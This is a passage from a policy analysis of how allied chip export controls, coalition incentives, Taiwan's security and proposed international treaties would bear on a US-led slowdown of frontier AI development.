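| Etching machines | US, Japan, South Korea | 3 | South Korea only, for the most advanced tools |
| Deposition machines | US, Japan, Netherlands, South Korea | 4 | South Korea only, for the most advanced tools |

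The United States can act on HBM and AI chips without waiting for the other governments, because its rules already apply to Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. It still needs those governments' help to catch companies that hide the real buyer, as Huawei did to get dies from TSMC. The Dutch and Japanese governments decide for themselves whether to restrict chipmaking machines, unless the MATCH Act or a new rule ends their exemptions from US rules.

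A control that needs two governments is exposed to backfilling, in which one country makes the sales the other has blocked. Suppose the Netherlands and Japan each choose whether to block sales of immersion machines to China. If both sell, each scores 0. If both block, each gains 6 in security and loses 4 in sales, for a score of 2. If only one blocks, China buys from the other. The seller gains 3 from its new customers, the blocker loses 4 in sales, and neither gains any security. The table gives the Dutch score first.

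| | Japan blocks | Japan sells |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands blocks | 2, 2 | −4, 3 |
| Netherlands sells | 3, −4 | 0, 0 |

The Netherlands does better by selling, whether Japan blocks or sells. It gets 3 instead of 2 if Japan blocks, and 0 instead of −4 if Japan sells. Japan faces the same choice, so both sell and get 0, although both would prefer the 2 they would each get if both blocked. With EUV machines, the Netherlands chooses alone and gets 2 by blocking or 0 by selling, so it blocks.

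An American penalty for selling could change this. With a penalty between 1 and 4, each government would block if it expected the other to block, and sell if it expected the other to sell. Above 4, each would block regardless. Paying governments the same amount to block would have the same effect. Between 1 and 4, each government would need to trust the other to block, so sharing licensing records could determine whether both do. Toshiba Machine broke CoCom's rules after it stopped trusting its competitors to follow them.

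The example exaggerates the danger for immersion machines, because Nikon could not quickly replace all of ASML's output. It fits etching better, because Tokyo Electron already sells tools that Lam Research is not allowed to sell. Governments also deal with each other year after year, so each has a reason to keep its word now to benefit later. A slowdown with a fixed end date weakens that reason, because a government that plans to drop its controls in month twelve has little to lose by licensing a sale in month eleven.

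### What a simulation of the blocs can prove

Le, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *GPS-BENCH*, used language models to play governments and companies responding to AI policies, including the American chip controls of October 2022. Each simulated actor had a history drawn from dated public records and could propose joint action to the others. Thirteen actors formed 77 coalitions, none of which included actors from both sides of the US-China divide. When the researchers instructed the actors to reach across that divide, 37 of 72 coalitions did.

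This is very weak evidence that allies would stay with Washington. Le and colleagues attribute the difference to their instruction and describe the division into blocs as a strong default assumption in the models. A model trained on years of news about American and Chinese rivalry will tend to reproduce that rivalry. The actors' histories also come from public records, which leave out most private negotiation.

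The method, which simulates each actor separately, also predicted whether a policy would help or harm each actor less accurately than a single model that considered them all at once. It scored 0.65 against the single model's 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and three rounds of messages between the simulated actors raised its score only to 0.70. The benchmark does not score the coalitions that the simulation predicts. In one example, the simulation produced a deal between Nvidia and Microsoft, but the two companies had actually made separate commitments to the same government programme.

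The Netherlands could weaken a control without joining a Chinese bloc, just by letting ASML go on repairing machines at SMIC. Counting coalitions would therefore be the wrong way to assess a slowdown, even if the simulation were accurate.

### Taiwan's security

Taiwan would judge a slowdown partly by whether it made a Chinese attack more likely. Critics of the "silicon shield", the idea that demand for TSMC's chips protects the island, argue that Beijing sees Taiwan as a question of sovereignty and might accept a large economic loss to take it. Export controls also weaken the shield's deterrent effect on China, because China loses less from a halt in TSMC's production if it is already barred from buying TSMC's best chips.

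A slowdown could also weaken the shield on the American side, because a president would have less immediate reason to risk a war over chips if American companies needed fewer new ones for a year. The need would return when development resumed, so a government that expected this would want to keep buying chips during the slowdown. Taiwan would therefore prefer a slowdown that limited training but did not reduce chip orders.

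A blockade of Taiwan would cut off most new AI chips for the United States. But chips already in American data centres would keep running, so the American lead would shrink much less than the supply of new chips.

Suppose the United States has 1,000 units of computing power and adds 1,000 a year, while China has 150 and adds 100 a year, half of them from foreign chips. After a normal year, the United States would have 2,000 units to China's 250, or 8 times as much. If a blockade cut American additions by 90% and left China with only its own chips, the totals would be 1,100 and 200, or 5.5 times as much. In the catch-up model, the US lead would shrink by 0.16 powers of ten, or about two months at g = 1.0 and four at g = 0.5.

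During a slowdown even that loss would matter less, because China would be catching up with a level the United States had already reached. In this example, the blockade would leave China with 200 units instead of 250, delaying it by one to two months. This estimate covers only chips, though. A president facing a blockade would probably order AI companies to resume work for the military, so the slowdown could end within a week.

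### Terms that might hold the allies

Washington could offer the four governments access to its best models. This would cost little and would meet the complaint that arose in June, but the United States could withdraw access within a day, as it did then. An ally could protect itself by running the model in its own data centres, but every extra copy of the weights would give Chinese spies another place to steal them, and a theft would end the lead that the allies were helping to protect.

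A purchase guarantee would offset the machine makers' losses more directly. ASML's finance chief estimates that a full ban on servicing in China would cost the company nearly €5 billion a year, based on 2025 sales. The United States could promise to buy machines of that value, or pay American chipmakers to order them early. The payments would have to continue for as long as the control did, and Congress would have to approve them every year. The extra machines would also produce more chips, which would be a problem if the government was trying to limit computing power.

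For Taiwan and South Korea, a guarantee could take the form of a stockpile. If American orders fell, the government could buy and store AI chips with their HBM, which would keep TSMC and SK Hynix busy and build a reserve in case of a blockade. Stored chips lose value quickly, so this would suit a slowdown of months better than one of years.

Making decisions jointly would do the most to settle how long allies had to keep their controls. CoCom's members could veto each other's exceptions, but allies are much less likely to get a veto over ending an American slowdown, because a president would not let the Dutch government decide whether American companies could respond to a Chinese breakthrough. Allies could more easily obtain a promise of several weeks' notice, although Washington would still make the decision. Pax Silica has no voting procedure that could provide either a veto or notice.

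A narrower promise may be worth more than consultation. Washington could agree that allied controls would lapse if it sold China chips above a set level of performance, such as the H200's. The Dutch could then tell ASML that giving up sales in China would not simply leave the market to Nvidia. The United States would lose nothing unless it sold those chips. But China could then undo allied controls by bargaining with Washington for chips, as it did over magnets in 2025.

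Belfield's proposed partnership between governments and companies goes furthest. The United States and its allies would carry out the largest training runs together, and chip access would encourage countries to join. Partners that owned part of the project could reasonably expect a vote on its next training run. Belfield expects the partnership to take years to build, starting with a pilot project, so it could be ready for a slowdown that began in 2027 only if the governments had started well before then.

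### The four places under an agreement that includes China

If the United States reached an agreement with China, it would need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to do less to keep chips from China and more to prove to both governments where every chip had gone.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty written for MIRI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause without a treaty would gain around six months, and that a deal between only the United States and China would hold for perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Their treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less computation than the most capable open models of 2025 used. Companies could keep running existing models under inspection.

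The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council. Other states could join, and the commentary mentions countries with "specific leverage over AI development", which would give the Netherlands a good claim. But the council could act only by consensus, so each new member would gain a veto, and Scher and colleagues want few members so that the council can act quickly.

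Inspectors would follow AI chips from the factories that make HBM and processors to the data centres that install them. Treaty members could normally sell AI chips to each other, so TSMC and SK Hynix might regain Chinese customers they cannot serve now, but the council could cap yearly production. Chipmaking machines would face stricter rules because a factory can produce chips for many years after its country leaves the treaty. Every transfer of a machine would need the council's consensus, so China could stop ASML from sending one to Intel, and the United States could stop ASML from sending one to SMIC. The Dutch government would lose the licensing decision that gives it influence today.

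Taiwan's position would be even weaker, because Beijing would not accept it as a state party. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its arrangement under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. The comparison is imperfect, since China has no veto over that agency's daily work but would have one over the new body. The draft treaty also contains a presumption against selling chipmaking machines to places outside it. Taiwan's arrangement would have to lift that presumption, or TSMC could not replace its machines.

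Belfield's plan gives the same places more influence. His Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the NPT, would forbid its members to export large quantities of advanced chips to any state that had not met agreed safety standards. An International AI Agency would help set the standards and check compliance. He argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea need to take an active part, because their companies control the supply. He expects China to stay out at first, partly because it is angry about the existing controls, but under the agreement it could regain access by accepting inspections.

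Belfield's plan relies on access to advanced chips to attract members, which is a strong inducement for the United Arab Emirates but a weaker one for Taiwan, whose factories make the chips. The five founding members would also lose sales whenever they refused a buyer, so they would face the backfilling problem again whenever more than one of them could supply the same product.

A complete halt to chip production would require the largest sacrifice from the four countries. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes a moratorium under which governments would stop making new AI chips worldwide. It would be easier to check than limits on training, because satellites and electricity records can show whether a large factory is running, and only dozens of factories do the most advanced production. The paper adds that one country might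 impose the moratorium alone as a last resort. Stopping production of most of the world's AI chips would mean shutting down production lines in Taiwan and South Korea, and the jobs would be lost there.
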